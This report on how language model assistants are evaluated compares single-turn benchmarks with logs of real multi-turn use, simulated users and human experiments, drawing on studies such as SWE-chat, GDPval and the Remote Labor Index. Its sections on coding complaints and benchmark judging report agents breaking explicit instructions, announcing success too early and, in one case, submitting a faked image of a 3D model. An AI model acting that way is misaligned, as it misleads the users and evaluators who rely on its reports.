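# Evaluating language model assistants in multi-turn, iterative use

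## A working session and a test prompt compared

A language model assistant is a program, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, that takes messages in ordinary language and writes replies. Many assistants can also open files, search the web or run code before they reply. People use them to draft letters, repair software, plan trips and check figures, commonly over several messages, because the first reply is often not quite what they wanted. Researchers, however, usually measure an assistant with a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks. They write out each task in full, send it to the model once and score the answer. They disagree about how well these scores predict what happens in ordinary work, and about what to measure instead.

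### One memo, six turns

In an invented example, the education manager of a small museum has to write the director a memo on next year's budget. She asks an assistant only for help with a budget memo and gets a neat page of headings with made-up figures. She then attaches last year's spreadsheet and gives a limit of $220,000. The assistant finds $238,000 of spending in the file and cuts $18,000, most of it from the salary of the part-time schools coordinator. But the limit applies only to the museum's own money, and an outside grant pays for $15,000 of the total. She tells the assistant that the grant does not count toward the limit, which reduces the necessary cut to $3,000.

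Then an email arrives from the director, who is thinking of abolishing the coordinator's post. The memo now has to defend the post, so the assistant rewrites it. She prints the draft and shows it to the finance officer, who sees that the salary line leaves out $6,000 of pension contributions. In her fifth message she gives the new figure without saying where it came from. In her sixth she asks for a single page and a less stiff tone. She then closes the assistant, rewrites the last sentence herself and sends the memo.

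Each of her messages, together with the assistant's reply and any tool use in between, is one *turn*. A *session* is all the turns a person spends with an assistant on one piece of work, and hers has six. Her opening message is an *underspecified request*, meaning that it omits information the assistant needs to do what she wants. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) define the term more strictly in *What Prompts Don't Say*: a prompt is underspecified if it leaves out essential requirements, so that several valid but inconsistent responses remain possible. Their example is a travel assistant whose instructions cover tone and bookings but not whether to mention visas or the July weather to someone planning a week in China.

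Leaving a requirement out of a prompt may do no harm. Yang and colleagues tested models from 2024 and early 2025 and found that in 41.1% of cases, the models met an unstated requirement almost every time. The share was 70.7% for format requirements and 22.9% for requirements that apply only in certain circumstances, such as a weather warning. An assistant will put a subject line on the manager's memo unasked, but it cannot guess the pension contributions. Yang and colleagues were mostly concerned with software developers, whose instructions have to work for many different users, whereas a person in a chat can keep going until one reply is good enough.

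The manager left out some details because she did not yet know them. People often find out what they want by seeing what they do not want, as the newsletter essay *Evaluating Multi-turn Human-AI Conversations* observes. Users also know things that they never type. For *ThoughtTrace*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,058 people to chat with assistants and privately note what they were thinking. One participant, an anxious and inexperienced traveller, asked for help preparing for a trip. In the notes, the participant called the resulting checklist generic and was annoyed that it overlooked the conference, but the next message asked only for a structured breakdown.

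### The same job as a test prompt

A test writer who wanted the museum memo in a benchmark might produce this:

> Write a memo of at most 350 words to the director of a museum, arguing that the education department should keep its part-time schools coordinator next year. Use the attached spreadsheet, and add $6,000 of pension contributions to the salary line. Spending from the museum's own funds must not exceed $220,000; the $15,000 grant does not count towards this. Keep the tone friendly.

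A *single-turn test* sends this to a model and scores the reply, with no further user messages. The prompt is deliberately complete. According to *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Claude's developer, Anthropic, two experts should independently reach the same verdict on a good test task, and the task description should make clear everything the grader checks. The guide mentions a benchmark task that asked for a script without naming a file path, while the tests assumed a particular one, so a model could fail because of the omission. Requests at work normally leave out details like this.

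The test prompt leaves out much of what happened in the session. It presents the facts all at once, so the model has no reason to ask a question. An assistant that answered the first message by asking about spending limits would have saved the manager some trouble, but this test can't reward that. The prompt also omits the earlier drafts. By the sixth turn, the assistant's input contained a wrong total, an abandoned goal and a draft that cut the salary of the person the assistant was now defending, and the model in the test sees none of these. The prompt keeps the finance officer's $6,000 but otherwise leaves her out. The manager's own work (noticing the mistake about the grant, knowing whom to ask, fixing the last sentence) no longer affects the result. The test writer could have written the prompt only after somebody had been through the session.

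*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that makes the same comparison with simpler material. It starts from a school arithmetic problem in which a boy makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. He gains 12 an hour, so he needs five hours. The experiment then splits the problem into five short messages, beginning with "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" and ending with the melting. A model that does the sum after the fourth message gets three hours, which would be correct if no snowballs melted.

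### What a follow-up message can do

Follow-up messages come in several kinds, and tests treat them differently. Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, describe what a user wants at any turn by four things: a function (the job to do), its arguments (the details), which of those details the user has disclosed so far, and the answer that would satisfy the request. *Revealing* information adds to the disclosed details and leaves the rest unchanged, as when someone looking for a restaurant in New York mentions being vegan. *Revising* changes a detail already disclosed, such as New York to Brooklyn. *Switching task* changes the function, such as from finding a restaurant to booking a table, but keeps some details. The manager revealed a spending limit, revised a salary figure, and switched from a plan for savings to a defence of a post.

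Two more kinds fall outside that scheme. A user may ask for *another version* that is shorter or plainer but keeps the same job and facts. A user may also be *repairing a misunderstanding*. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026), which sorts students' messages to ChatGPT, classes "write that in simpler words" as a follow-up request and "no i mean without using boolean" as a repair.

Repairs and revisions look alike in a transcript because both overwrite something. A revision follows a change in the user's wishes, so the assistant's earlier reply was right when given. A repair follows a reply that missed what the user already wanted, perhaps because the request was poorly worded. The manager's message about the grant could be either, and only she knows that she meant the museum's own money from the start. A scorer will count an error against the assistant if they call the message a repair, but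 not if they call it a revision. *Pushback* is any user message that corrects, rejects or reports a failure in the assistant's work, whatever the reason for it.

Counts of these kinds of message depend heavily on the labels used. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) classifies messages from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and finds that about 31% of all user messages are renewed attempts at an earlier request. Jin and colleagues report 2.9% for re-attempts and revisions and 2.3% for new variations. The two studies differ in their people and tasks as well as their labels. Jin and colleagues have a category for extending or deepening the previous task, which covers 57.0% of messages. The WildChat scheme has no such category, so a message such as "now add the pension line" must be counted as either a new request or a re-attempt.

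### Counting turns

An assistant with tools may do a lot between two user messages. To use the manager's spreadsheet, it might open the file, list the sheets, add up a column, find some text among the numbers, clean the column and add it up again, which makes six tool calls in one turn. Because the model chooses each call based on the previous result, the loop resembles a conversation, and some writers, including Anthropic, also call its steps turns. Anthropic's example of a multi-turn test is a coding agent (a model that works through such a loop) that receives one task, calls tools, and has its program checked at the end. No user writes anything after the first message, so a test can contain hundreds of tool calls but only one turn in the sense used for the museum memo. Jin and colleagues count every message as a turn, so their median of 8 per conversation amounts to about four exchanges.

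In practice, sessions with more user turns also have more tool calls. *PersonaForge* (Lv, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined 16,000 sessions with tool-using assistants, half of them from the logs of an assistant deployed internally. Sessions with one user message averaged 9.6 tool calls. Longer sessions averaged 99.3 calls and 25.8 user messages, about four calls per message, though the median was 10 messages. Users were reacting to the files and results that the calls produced. Tack and colleagues test both together, using software repair tasks that run to as many as seven user turns and allow most models 100 tool calls in each. Unlike a long tool loop under one fixed instruction, such a test can show whether a model adapts when a user changes the request.

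### Checks and scores

A *verifier* is an automatic check of a result against a known answer, such as a set of unit tests (small programs that test other programs) or a comparison with a database. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking assistant may say in its last message that it has booked a flight, and the verifier checks whether the reservation is in the database. A verifier could add up the figures in the museum memo and count its words, but it could not check whether the argument would persuade a director. For such questions, testers use human readers or an *LLM judge*, a large language model (LLM) that grades or labels another model's output or a whole conversation.

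A *user simulator* is a language model that testers instruct or train to play the user. Its instructions usually contain a character to play, facts to hold back, and advice on how slowly to reveal them. *Evaluating Multi-turn Human-AI Conversations* describes a travel-planning test in which the simulator's hidden facts were a party of two, two cities in New York, a preference for Mexican and Indian food, and a budget of $6,300.

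The *standalone score* measures how well the model does a task by itself. The *assisted score* measures how well a person does the same task with the model's help. *Uplift* is the difference between what people achieve with the model and what comparable people achieve without it. Suppose that expert readers accept 80 of 100 memos that the model writes from the full prompt, 70 of 100 from managers who use the model, and 60 of 100 from managers who work alone. In this hypothetical case, the standalone score is 80, the assisted score is 70 and the uplift is 10 points, which shows why the standalone score can't be used as a measure of uplift.

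*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) also cautions that a high benchmark score does not imply that users of the model will do better on real tasks. It prefers "treatment effect" to "uplift" as its main term because "uplift" presupposes an improvement, and access to a model may change nothing or make people perform worse. The term is used loosely elsewhere too. OpenAI, for example, has applied it to gains from one version of a model to the next. As this report defines it, uplift can be zero or negative. The word "comparable" in the definition means that people should be assigned at random to work with or without the model, since those who choose to use one may already be more skilled or motivated.

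### Why no script fits every conversation

Each reply changes what the user says next. If the assistant had asked about the budget at the start, the manager might have mentioned the grant then, and there would have been no correction in the third turn. A different assistant's replies would have led to a different conversation, so no fixed script of user messages suits every model, and no answer key for one conversation fits the rest. Even with only three possible replies at each of six turns, there would be 729 conversations to prepare for. Li, Shen and colleagues (2025) describe the difference in terms of probability in their survey, *Beyond Single-Turn*. In a static test, the conversation history is fixed beforehand, and the model's reply doesn't affect what follows. In an interactive test, the next user message comes from a probability distribution that depends on both the history and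 the reply.

Recorded conversations have the same problem. A log records how the user responded to the reply she got, but not how she would have responded to a different one. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) replays conversations with the user's messages held fixed to measure how the assistant's own earlier replies affect the outcome, and it states that its estimates exclude any later adaptation by the user.

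Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TurnFlow*, measured how much this matters. They used a simulated user that reacts to the model under test, and picked scenarios in which one model passed and another failed, each in its own live conversation. When they gave the failing model the user messages recorded with the passing one, it passed in 45.8% of cases. When they gave the passing model the messages recorded with the failing one, it failed in 54.2% of cases. Replaying a model's own earlier conversation changed the verdict in only 3.6% of cases, so random variation between runs explains little of the effect.

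These cases were chosen because two models disagreed, and the rates would be lower across all scenarios. On a matched set of 200 cases, Chen and colleagues found almost the same overall pass rate with replayed messages (35.0%) as with the live simulated user (36.5%). The average can evidently stay about the same even when individual verdicts are biased towards whichever model the recording came from, which is a problem for anyone using recordings to compare models.

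### Five views on how to test

Some researchers would start from records of real use, because these show what people ask for and complain about. Others prefer a single complete request, because every model gets the same task and every answer gets the same check. A compromise is to spread a task with a known answer over several turns, so that the original verifier can still check the final answer. Some researchers favor simulated users, which can respond to the model at a scale that would be slow and expensive with people. Others run experiments with people, because they think an assistant should be judged by what its users achieve compared with people who work without it.

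## The case for starting from records of real use

Advocates of records argue that test writers should find out what people ask assistants to do before deciding what to test. A typical coding benchmark describes a bug or a new feature in full and checks the program that the agent produces. But *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), which collected sessions between programmers and coding agents, found that 18.2% of user messages asked for an explanation of existing code or behaviour, and only 12.1% asked for new code. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds that a benchmark run usually has no developer in it. Such a run can show that an agent failed, but not how a developer would notice the failure or what it would take to correct it.

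### How often people revise and correct

Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) aims to measure how skilfully people use Claude. It starts from a list of 24 behaviours that its designers associate with safe and effective use of AI. Eleven of these are visible in a chat, such as specifying a format or questioning Claude's reasoning. The rest, such as being honest about AI's part in a piece of work, happen outside it. Anthropic took 9,830 conversations from one week in January 2026 and had a Claude model label each of the 11 behaviours as present or absent.

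Users iterated in 85.7% of the conversations, meaning they built on earlier exchanges instead of accepting the first response. Those conversations contained an average of 2.67 other behaviours, compared with 1.33 in the rest. Users in them were also 5.6 times as likely to question Claude's reasoning and four times as likely to point out missing context.

The 85.7% figure covers only conversations with several exchanges, so the share of all Claude conversations that involve iteration must be lower. Anthropic also screened out greetings, test messages and small talk. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, found that 63% of 100,000 English-language conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, contained only one user message. If Claude users behaved the same way, and 85.7% of their longer conversations involved iteration, the share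 for all conversations would be about 32%. This is only an illustration, because the two services differ. Conversation length may explain the gap between 2.67 and 1.33, since more messages give a user more opportunities to show any behaviour and Anthropic reports no adjustment for length.

In 12.3% of the conversations, Claude produced an artifact, such as a document, code or an interactive tool. Users gave more direction in these conversations, and were 14.7 percentage points more likely to clarify their goal and 14.5 points more likely to specify a format. But they were 5.2 points less likely to point out missing context, 3.7 points less likely to check facts and 3.1 points less likely to question the reasoning. People may trust work that looks finished, or they may check it outside the chat by running the code or showing the draft to a colleague.

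Programming leaves fuller records, because programmers save successive versions of their work. They keep a project's files in a *repository* and save each set of changes as a *commit*. An open-source tool called Entire.io logs each session with a coding agent, links it to the resulting commit, and marks which lines the agent wrote and which the human wrote. Some developers who use it publish their logs on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and Baumann and colleagues compiled the SWE-chat dataset from these logs. The September 2026 version contains almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 repositories, with 229,000 user messages and 2 million tool calls.

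In the sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, users pushed back in 45.7% of turns and interrupted the agent in another 4.5%. Baumann and colleagues also sorted sessions by how the user directed the agent. *Expert nitpickers* have a stable goal and correct how the agent carries it out. *Vague requesters* leave most decisions to the agent. *Mind changers* alter the goal partway through. Nitpickers were the most common, even in sessions where the agent wrote virtually all of the committed code, where they accounted for 36.7%. Mind changers accounted for only 4.6% of those sessions and 8.0% of the others. Most of the pushback therefore probably came from people who knew roughly what they wanted and weren't getting it.

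### What people keep and what they object to

Because the logs identify the author of each line, Baumann and colleagues could measure how much of an agent's work people keep. They replayed all the agent's edits in order and checked which of its lines were still in the commit. In SWE-chat, 59.4% of the lines the agent wrote were still there, a figure they call *coding efficiency*. Lines that the agent wrote and later replaced itself lower coding efficiency. The *code survival rate*, which was 65.4%, excludes those lines and measures how much of the agent's final code the developer kept. Suppose an agent writes 100 lines, replaces 20 of them with new ones, and the developer commits 60 of the final 100. The agent has written 120 lines, so its coding efficiency is 50%, while its code survival rate is 60%. The SWE-chat figures come from the 47.7% of sessions that the researchers could match cleanly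 to commits.

Neither figure quite measures quality. Coding efficiency was higher (65.0%) when the agent wrote virtually all the code, but Baumann and colleagues cannot tell whether that code was better or its users were less careful.

Coding efficiency was 44.3% in the first release of SWE-chat, in April 2026, and about 15 points higher in the September release. Agents may well have improved in that time, but the number of sessions also more than tripled, the number of repositories grew from 205 to 707, and Claude Code's share of sessions fell from 85% to 68.8%. Pushback did not fall as efficiency rose. Tang and colleagues cite an April figure of 41% of turns, slightly below September's. Because the two releases describe different people using different tools, the rise in efficiency doesn't show that any one agent improved.

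The best source on the content of the complaints is the study by Tang and colleagues, which covers 20,574 coding sessions from 1,639 repositories. It overlaps with SWE-chat, since 5,785 of the sessions come from the earlier release. The rest come from SpecStory, a tool that exports chat histories. GPT-5.4 read each session in full and listed the episodes in which the developer corrected or objected to something the agent had done, with quotations as evidence.

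The first lists were poor. The researchers checked 100 entries by hand and found that the model had flagged conduct as bad even when the developer had not complained, and had attributed faults to agents without evidence in the log. They therefore had the model compare every claim with its quotations in a second pass, which reduced the number of episodes from 29,896 to 16,118. Two experts then read 200 of these and judged 93% to be genuine. They also looked for missed episodes in 30 sessions and gave the lists an average of 1.77 for completeness, on a scale where 2 meant nothing was missing.

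An episode could have more than one label. In 38% of them, the agent broke an explicit instruction, for example by expanding a minimal database change into a full migration. In 27%, it misread what the developer wanted, for example by building a page with infinite scrolling when the developer wanted separate pages. In 23%, it misreported its own work, usually by announcing success too early. Faulty code ranked fourth, at 18%. The rate of such episodes fell between February 2025 and April 2026, but broken instructions and false reports made up a growing share of them.

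This is good evidence for the advocates' view. Unit tests are designed to find faulty code, but they would not detect that an agent kept asking for confirmation after the developer had told it to stop.

The ranking depends on what people complain about. Tang and colleagues count an episode only if the developer objects in the chat, so they miss cases where the developer repairs the code by hand, clicks "undo" or never notices the problem. They expect to miss some kinds of problem more than others, because people tend to protest when an agent ignores an instruction but may fix a small slip themselves. Faulty code is therefore probably more common than 18% suggests. Only 9.33% of episodes contain a visible resolution, since users seldom write to say that something now works.

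### Who asks for missing information

Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, studied how often users and assistants ask each other to clear things up. *Grounding* is the linguists' term for how people in conversation make sure they understand each other. In logs from WildChat and Microsoft's Bing Chat, users clarified something in 6% of their messages and models in 2%. Users also asked 15.6 times as many follow-up questions as models did. Instead of asking, models often answered more than the user had reasonably asked for, doing so in 45% of their replies.

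This doesn't mean that models should ask three times as often. Shaikh and colleagues also examined MultiWOZ, a collection in which people play the assistant, and they too clarified in 2% of their messages. The users clarified less often, in 3% of messages instead of 6%. The tasks differ across the three collections, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that when an assistant asks matters more than how often it asks.

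The researchers built a benchmark, RIFTS, to test this timing. They trained a small model to predict, from a user's first message alone, whether the user would next have to repair or clarify something, ask for more, or do neither. They then picked 1,740 first messages from WildChat for which the prediction was confident and correct. "I need to remove a heart" calls for a question, whereas a request to convert between data types in the programming language Rust does not. Models from 2024 and early 2025 averaged 23%, below the 33% expected from guessing. When no question was needed, they did not ask one 96% of the time, but when one was needed, they asked it only 2% of the time.

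Asking is still rare in newer logs. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of the turns in SWE-chat.

### Habits of asking

A test writer who relies on old prompts may miss changes in how people write them. *How to Do Things with Prompts* (Šekrst and Karlić, 2026) compared 1,000 English prompts to ChatGPT from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025, taken from conversations that users shared publicly. Among prompts that asked for a task rather than a fact, the share that named the action fell from 62.9% to 48.0%. A user who would once have typed "translate this to English" might now type only "to English". Some of the fall occurred because more of the 2025 prompts came from the middle of conversations, where the context makes the verb unnecessary. But the share also fell among opening messages, from 67.6% to 55.4%.

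Šekrst and Karlić found that fragments and pasted text without any instruction rose from about 8% to 17% of all requests, but they did not measure length. They can't tell whether individuals changed their habits or new kinds of people started using ChatGPT. In a preliminary look at online forums about prompt writing, they found the opposite trend, towards more explicit prompts.

*Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026) followed individual users instead. It took the opening messages of 7,955 WildChat users and separated the task from the wording around it, such as "please", "I need" or "can you". Regular users kept bringing new kinds of task at a steady rate, about two for every three sessions, but their wording settled into two to four types within about five sessions. Different users settled on different wordings and showed no sign of converging on a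 best one.

A benchmark that phrases every task in the same careful style will therefore match the habits of few real users. These habits can also change. When 246 of the users moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, they began to vary their wording again. A new model can change the requests that people send, which makes existing logs less useful for evaluating that model.

### Whose sessions are on record

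Most public logs come from volunteers. The contributors to SWE-chat had adopted a new tool and agreed to publish their work, and about 16% of the sessions come from the toolmaker's own repository. The sample also leaves out some of the worst sessions, because no log is published when a developer abandons the agent's work entirely and commits nothing. An LLM judge gave the recorded sessions an average of 73.2 out of 100 for success. Baumann and colleagues calculate that if 20% of all sessions had been abandoned and scored zero, the overall average would be 58.6.

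WildChat's contributors received free access to ChatGPT in return for letting researchers publish their conversations. In *A paradox of AI fluency*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) found that 22% of their sample of about 27,000 WildChat conversations came from two sources. One was a template, popular in 2023, for writing prompts for the image generator Midjourney. The other was apparently a bot in a chat group for Blockman Go, an online game. Both are real use, but few testers would want them to make up a fifth of a benchmark.

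AI companies can avoid the volunteer problem by analysing their own traffic. Anthropic has studied about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people, whereas SWE-chat has 589 users. But outside researchers can't reread or relabel Anthropic's sessions. The two kinds of source also sometimes give different results. Baumann and colleagues note that their 3% rate of clarifying questions is much lower than the rate Anthropic researchers had reported for the same product.

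Researchers can at least check whether a pattern holds in more than one sample. Tang and colleagues found more broken instructions in sessions run from the command line (where users type commands in a text window) than in sessions inside a code editor. Because most of the command-line sessions came from SWE-chat, they repeated the comparison with SpecStory alone, and the difference remained. Volunteer logs are better evidence that a problem exists than of how common it is among all users.

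### Iteration as skill or as trouble

Users sometimes iterate because the assistant made a mistake, although Anthropic counts iteration as a sign of skill. The museum manager sent her third message, about the grant, because the assistant had cut the wrong amount. *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2025) examined 378 multi-turn coding conversations and found that satisfaction fell as conversations grew longer and users spent more of their messages correcting errors.

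Potts and Sudhof's study of fluency tried to reconcile the two readings. They had a Claude model rate how skilfully each WildChat user worked, and a panel of models look for failures. Of the conversations with the most fluent users, 64% contained a failure, compared with 24% for the least fluent. The most fluent users also attempted harder tasks, averaging 3.1 on a five-point complexity scale, compared with 1.5 for the least fluent. Their failures were also easier to see, because they openly reacted to 59% of them, while the least fluent users reacted to 12% of theirs.

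Combined, these figures put failures that the user gave no sign of noticing at about 14% of fluent users' conversations and 21% of other users' conversations. By that measure the fluent users did better, although counting complaints would make their sessions look far worse. Part of this pattern comes from the method, because the judge treated refining and questioning an answer as signs of fluency, and those same messages make failures visible.

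In their larger study, Potts and Sudhof tagged 63% of WildChat conversations as failures of some kind. In 79% of those, the user showed no sign of a problem, so a company that watched only for complaints would have missed most of the failures. But many of these users sent only one message, so there was no later message in which they could have complained. Among conversations with more than one user message, the share of failures in which the user showed no sign of a problem falls to 50%. The most common type of silent failure was the "walkaway", in which the conversation ends abruptly, though some people leave without a word because they got what they wanted.

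An advocate of records can answer that a log can include more than messages. In SWE-chat, the commit shows whether the user kept the work after complaining about it. For ThoughtTrace, Jin and colleagues asked users to note their thoughts as they went along. Such evidence is much harder to collect for a memo or a travel plan than for code.

### How far to trust the labels

Nearly all of these counts rely on LLM judges. Baumann and colleagues used a small model to find pushback in SWE-chat because a more accurate one would have cost too much to run on such long transcripts. The small model agreed with the researchers' final labels on whether a message was pushback in 79 of 100 cases. Two human annotators, working separately, agreed with each other 94% of the time.

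How far the observed pushback rate of 45.7% is from the true rate depends on which kind of error the judge makes. If the judge is equally likely to mistake pushback for ordinary messages and ordinary messages for pushback, the errors nearly cancel, and the true rate is about 43%. If all the errors were false alarms, the true rate would be about 25%, and if they were all misses, it would be about 67%.

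Definitions matter even more. The SWE-chat judge is told to count "on second thought, skip the tests" as a correction, although the agent has done nothing wrong. Tang and colleagues required evidence of a breakdown and found only about five episodes per 100 user turns in command-line sessions. Most of those sessions came from the earlier SWE-chat release. An episode can span several turns, which explains some of the difference, but similar sessions can still yield a rate of nearly one in two or one in twenty, depending on what researchers count.

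Judges can also agree with each other and still be wrong. In the study of silent failures, two models agreed on 94% of conversations when both read the same short summary of warning signs, but on 86% when they read the conversations themselves. The shared summary probably made agreement easier, and neither figure measures how often the models were right. Baumann and colleagues warn against taking the labels from their own judge at face value, and advise readers to use them mainly to find cases worth reading. Their figures for surviving code come from comparing files, so they don't depend on a judge's labels.

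### No comparison group

In SWE-chat, commits written almost entirely by an agent introduced 0.47 likely security flaws per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.12 for commits written by humans. Agents may write less secure code, or the developers, who chose which jobs to hand over, may have given them riskier or less important ones. Anthropic (2026) reports that people who have used Claude for longer attempt higher-value tasks and get successful responses more often. Practice may have taught them to use it well, or people who got poor results may have stopped using it.

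Statistical adjustment can narrow the possible explanations. Zhu and colleagues, for instance, adjusted for each person's general tendency to use words like "please" before concluding that early wording predicts later wording, and they still make no causal claim. Advocates can fairly reply that they want records to identify which problems deserve an experiment, since researchers would otherwise have to guess.

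### Records and new models

For a tester, the main problem with a log is that its users were reacting to a different model. The simplest way around this is to send only the opening messages to the new model. Potts and Sudhof did this with 2,000 WildChat conversations and found that models from 2025 and 2026 failed far less often than the original models. They used only conversations with a single user message because they did not trust a simulated user to supply the next one. They also report that most of the remaining failures were still silent, but that is almost inevitable when the user never gets a second message.

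RIFTS makes more ambitious use of opening messages, because it scores a new model on whether it asks for clarification where real users went on to have trouble. The old models affect this benchmark too. One prompt asks for a prediction of a football match between Blackburn Rovers and West Bromwich Albion. Shaikh and colleagues class it as needing clarification, a category that includes requests for live information that the models of the time could not look up. An assistant that can search the web might answer straight away, and would lose the point for doing so.

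For longer sessions, a tester also has to supply the user's side of the conversation. SWE-Together, a benchmark derived from SWE-chat, turns recorded sessions into tasks that an agent can run, with a simulated user based on the original one.

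## The case for testing with one complete request

A single-turn test doesn't need anyone to play the user, because the test writer has already written the only user message. Defenders of these tests see this as their main strength, since every model receives the same words and none gets a clearer explanation or a more patient user than another.

Suppose two museum managers each try a different assistant on the budget memo. The first mentions the grant at the start and gets a usable draft, while the second forgets it and needs three more turns. The second assistant looks worse, although the managers caused the difference. Testers could recruit many managers and assign them to assistants at random so that such differences average out, but this is slow and expensive. If both assistants receive the complete prompt, a manager's forgetfulness can't affect the result. A complete prompt also avoids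 the bias that Chen and colleagues found in replayed conversations, where the recorded messages favoured the model whose replies had originally elicited them.

The test is also easy to repeat. A model can answer the same prompt well once and badly the next time, so testers run each prompt several times and count the passes. If a verifier does the scoring, extra runs need only computing time, and testers can give the same tasks to next year's models. But computing time is no longer negligible. *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, a results page from the independent benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, lists that model at about 44 minutes and $26.54 per task at its highest setting. Five runs of 100 such tasks would cost about $13,000.

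### Handing over whole jobs

A newer argument is that people increasingly work by making one complete request. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) describes a shift "from single interactions to delegated, long-horizon tasks", in which agents run for minutes or hours without help. Someone who writes a full brief, starts an agent and comes back later has had a one-turn session, however many tool calls the agent made. A test with one request and a long unattended run reproduces that session closely.

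*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence from Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other work. Between the start of 2026 and June, the share of individual users who submitted at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold. More than 10% of users managed three or more agents at once at some point each week, which leaves less time to supervise each one.

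These figures show that people are delegating bigger jobs, but not that they write complete briefs or leave the agent alone afterwards. A user who submits a single large task counts towards the tenfold rise, even if their other requests are small.

### GDPval

Two benchmarks apply the single-turn design to professional work. The first, *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), covers 44 occupations from nine large sectors of the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks based on their own work. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and the *deliverable*, the finished document, spreadsheet or other product that the professional made. Reviewers checked each task five times on average, and the writers revised it between checks. The full set has 1,320 tasks, of which OpenAI has published 220.

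To score a model, experts in the same occupation read the request and rank two or more deliverables without being told who or what made them. The main result is how often they rank the model's work as equal to or better than the professional's. For Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in the first round, this was 47.6% of the time. The experts could sometimes guess which model had produced a deliverable, since Grok occasionally mentioned its own name.

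Expert grading takes much more work than running a verifier. Each comparison took an expert over an hour, and the published tasks required 1,980 comparisons per model, because each model attempted every task three times and three experts graded each attempt. OpenAI also trained a model to do the grading. It agreed with the experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time.

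Patwardhan and colleagues also estimated how much time a professional would save. GPT-5 finished tasks about 90 times as fast as the experts, but someone has to check the result. They imagined an expert who asks the model once, reviews its work and does the whole job by hand if the work is not good enough:

> expected time = model's time + review time + (1 − win rate) × expert's time

Experts took an average of 404 minutes to do the work themselves and 109 minutes to review the model's work. With one attempt from GPT-5, which had a win rate of 39%, the expected time is about 360 minutes, making the expert only 1.12 times as fast as without the model. Allowing unlimited fresh attempts raises this to 1.39. Patwardhan and colleagues consider the second estimate too low, because a real professional would adjust the prompt after a poor attempt.

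The reasons the models lost also suggest that one-shot scores can be too low. Gemini and Grok often failed to provide files they had promised, and GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors. A user could point out either problem in one sentence and might well get a usable result.

Patwardhan and colleagues list the design among GDPval's limitations, calling the tasks "precisely-specified and one-shot, not interactive". They point out that at work it often takes effort to discover what the task is, and say they are working on more interactive versions. The results reported for new models in November 2026 included scores on a variant called GDPval-AA. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) that these scores still come from a judge who evaluates the deliverable.

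### The Remote Labor Index

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) bought most of the material for the second benchmark, *Remote Labor Index*, from freelancers on Upwork, a website where clients hire people for individual jobs. Each of the 240 projects has a written brief, input files and the work a professional produced. The projects include animation, architecture, game development and data analysis, and half took the professional more than 11.5 hours.

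An agent receives the brief and the files. Three people then compare its work with the professional's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The majority decides, and the *automation rate* is the share of projects accepted. In early trials, Mazeika and colleagues found detailed checklists inadequate, because work could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards.

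In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or about six projects. By July 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2 in November, about twice the score of the next-best models in its comparison.

Because the briefs in the Index stayed the same, easier jobs or more skilful users can't explain this rise, though they might explain the rise in surviving code in the SWE-chat logs.

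The setup around the models did change, though. *AI打工大排行* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that the July tests added a second agent that acted as a demanding client. It opened the files, compared them with the brief and sent the work back until it accepted the result or the budget ran out. Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on a project, while the other models could spend only $50. The scores therefore measure a model together with its tools and budget, which weakens the claim that differences in a single-turn test come from the model alone. The second agent also added some iteration, but it could only enforce what was in the brief.

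The judging is less certain than the evaluators' agreement rate suggests. Mazeika and colleagues report 94.4% agreement, measured when agents failed almost every project. Two people who each accepted 2.5% of projects at random would agree about 95% of the time. Agreement is more informative now that agents pass two projects in five, and Mazeika and colleagues expected it to fall as the agents' work became more complex. AI judges cannot yet replace human evaluators. In the July tests, they put GPT-5.5's automation rate at nearly three times the human evaluators' figure. In one project, GPT-5.5 had submitted a faked picture of a 3D model, and a judge could detect the fake only by opening the model itself.

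### How often agents finish unaided

Benchmarks can't show how often delegation works on the requests people write. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November report on the company's researchers, addresses this more directly. It estimates that in October agents completed, without any human intervention, 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. The success rate also depended on the kind of work. Between August and mid-October, it was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

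OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they assign to agents (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task*, 2026). If they learned to keep unsuitable tasks for themselves, the success rate would rise even with the same model. A fixed set of tasks avoids this ambiguity.

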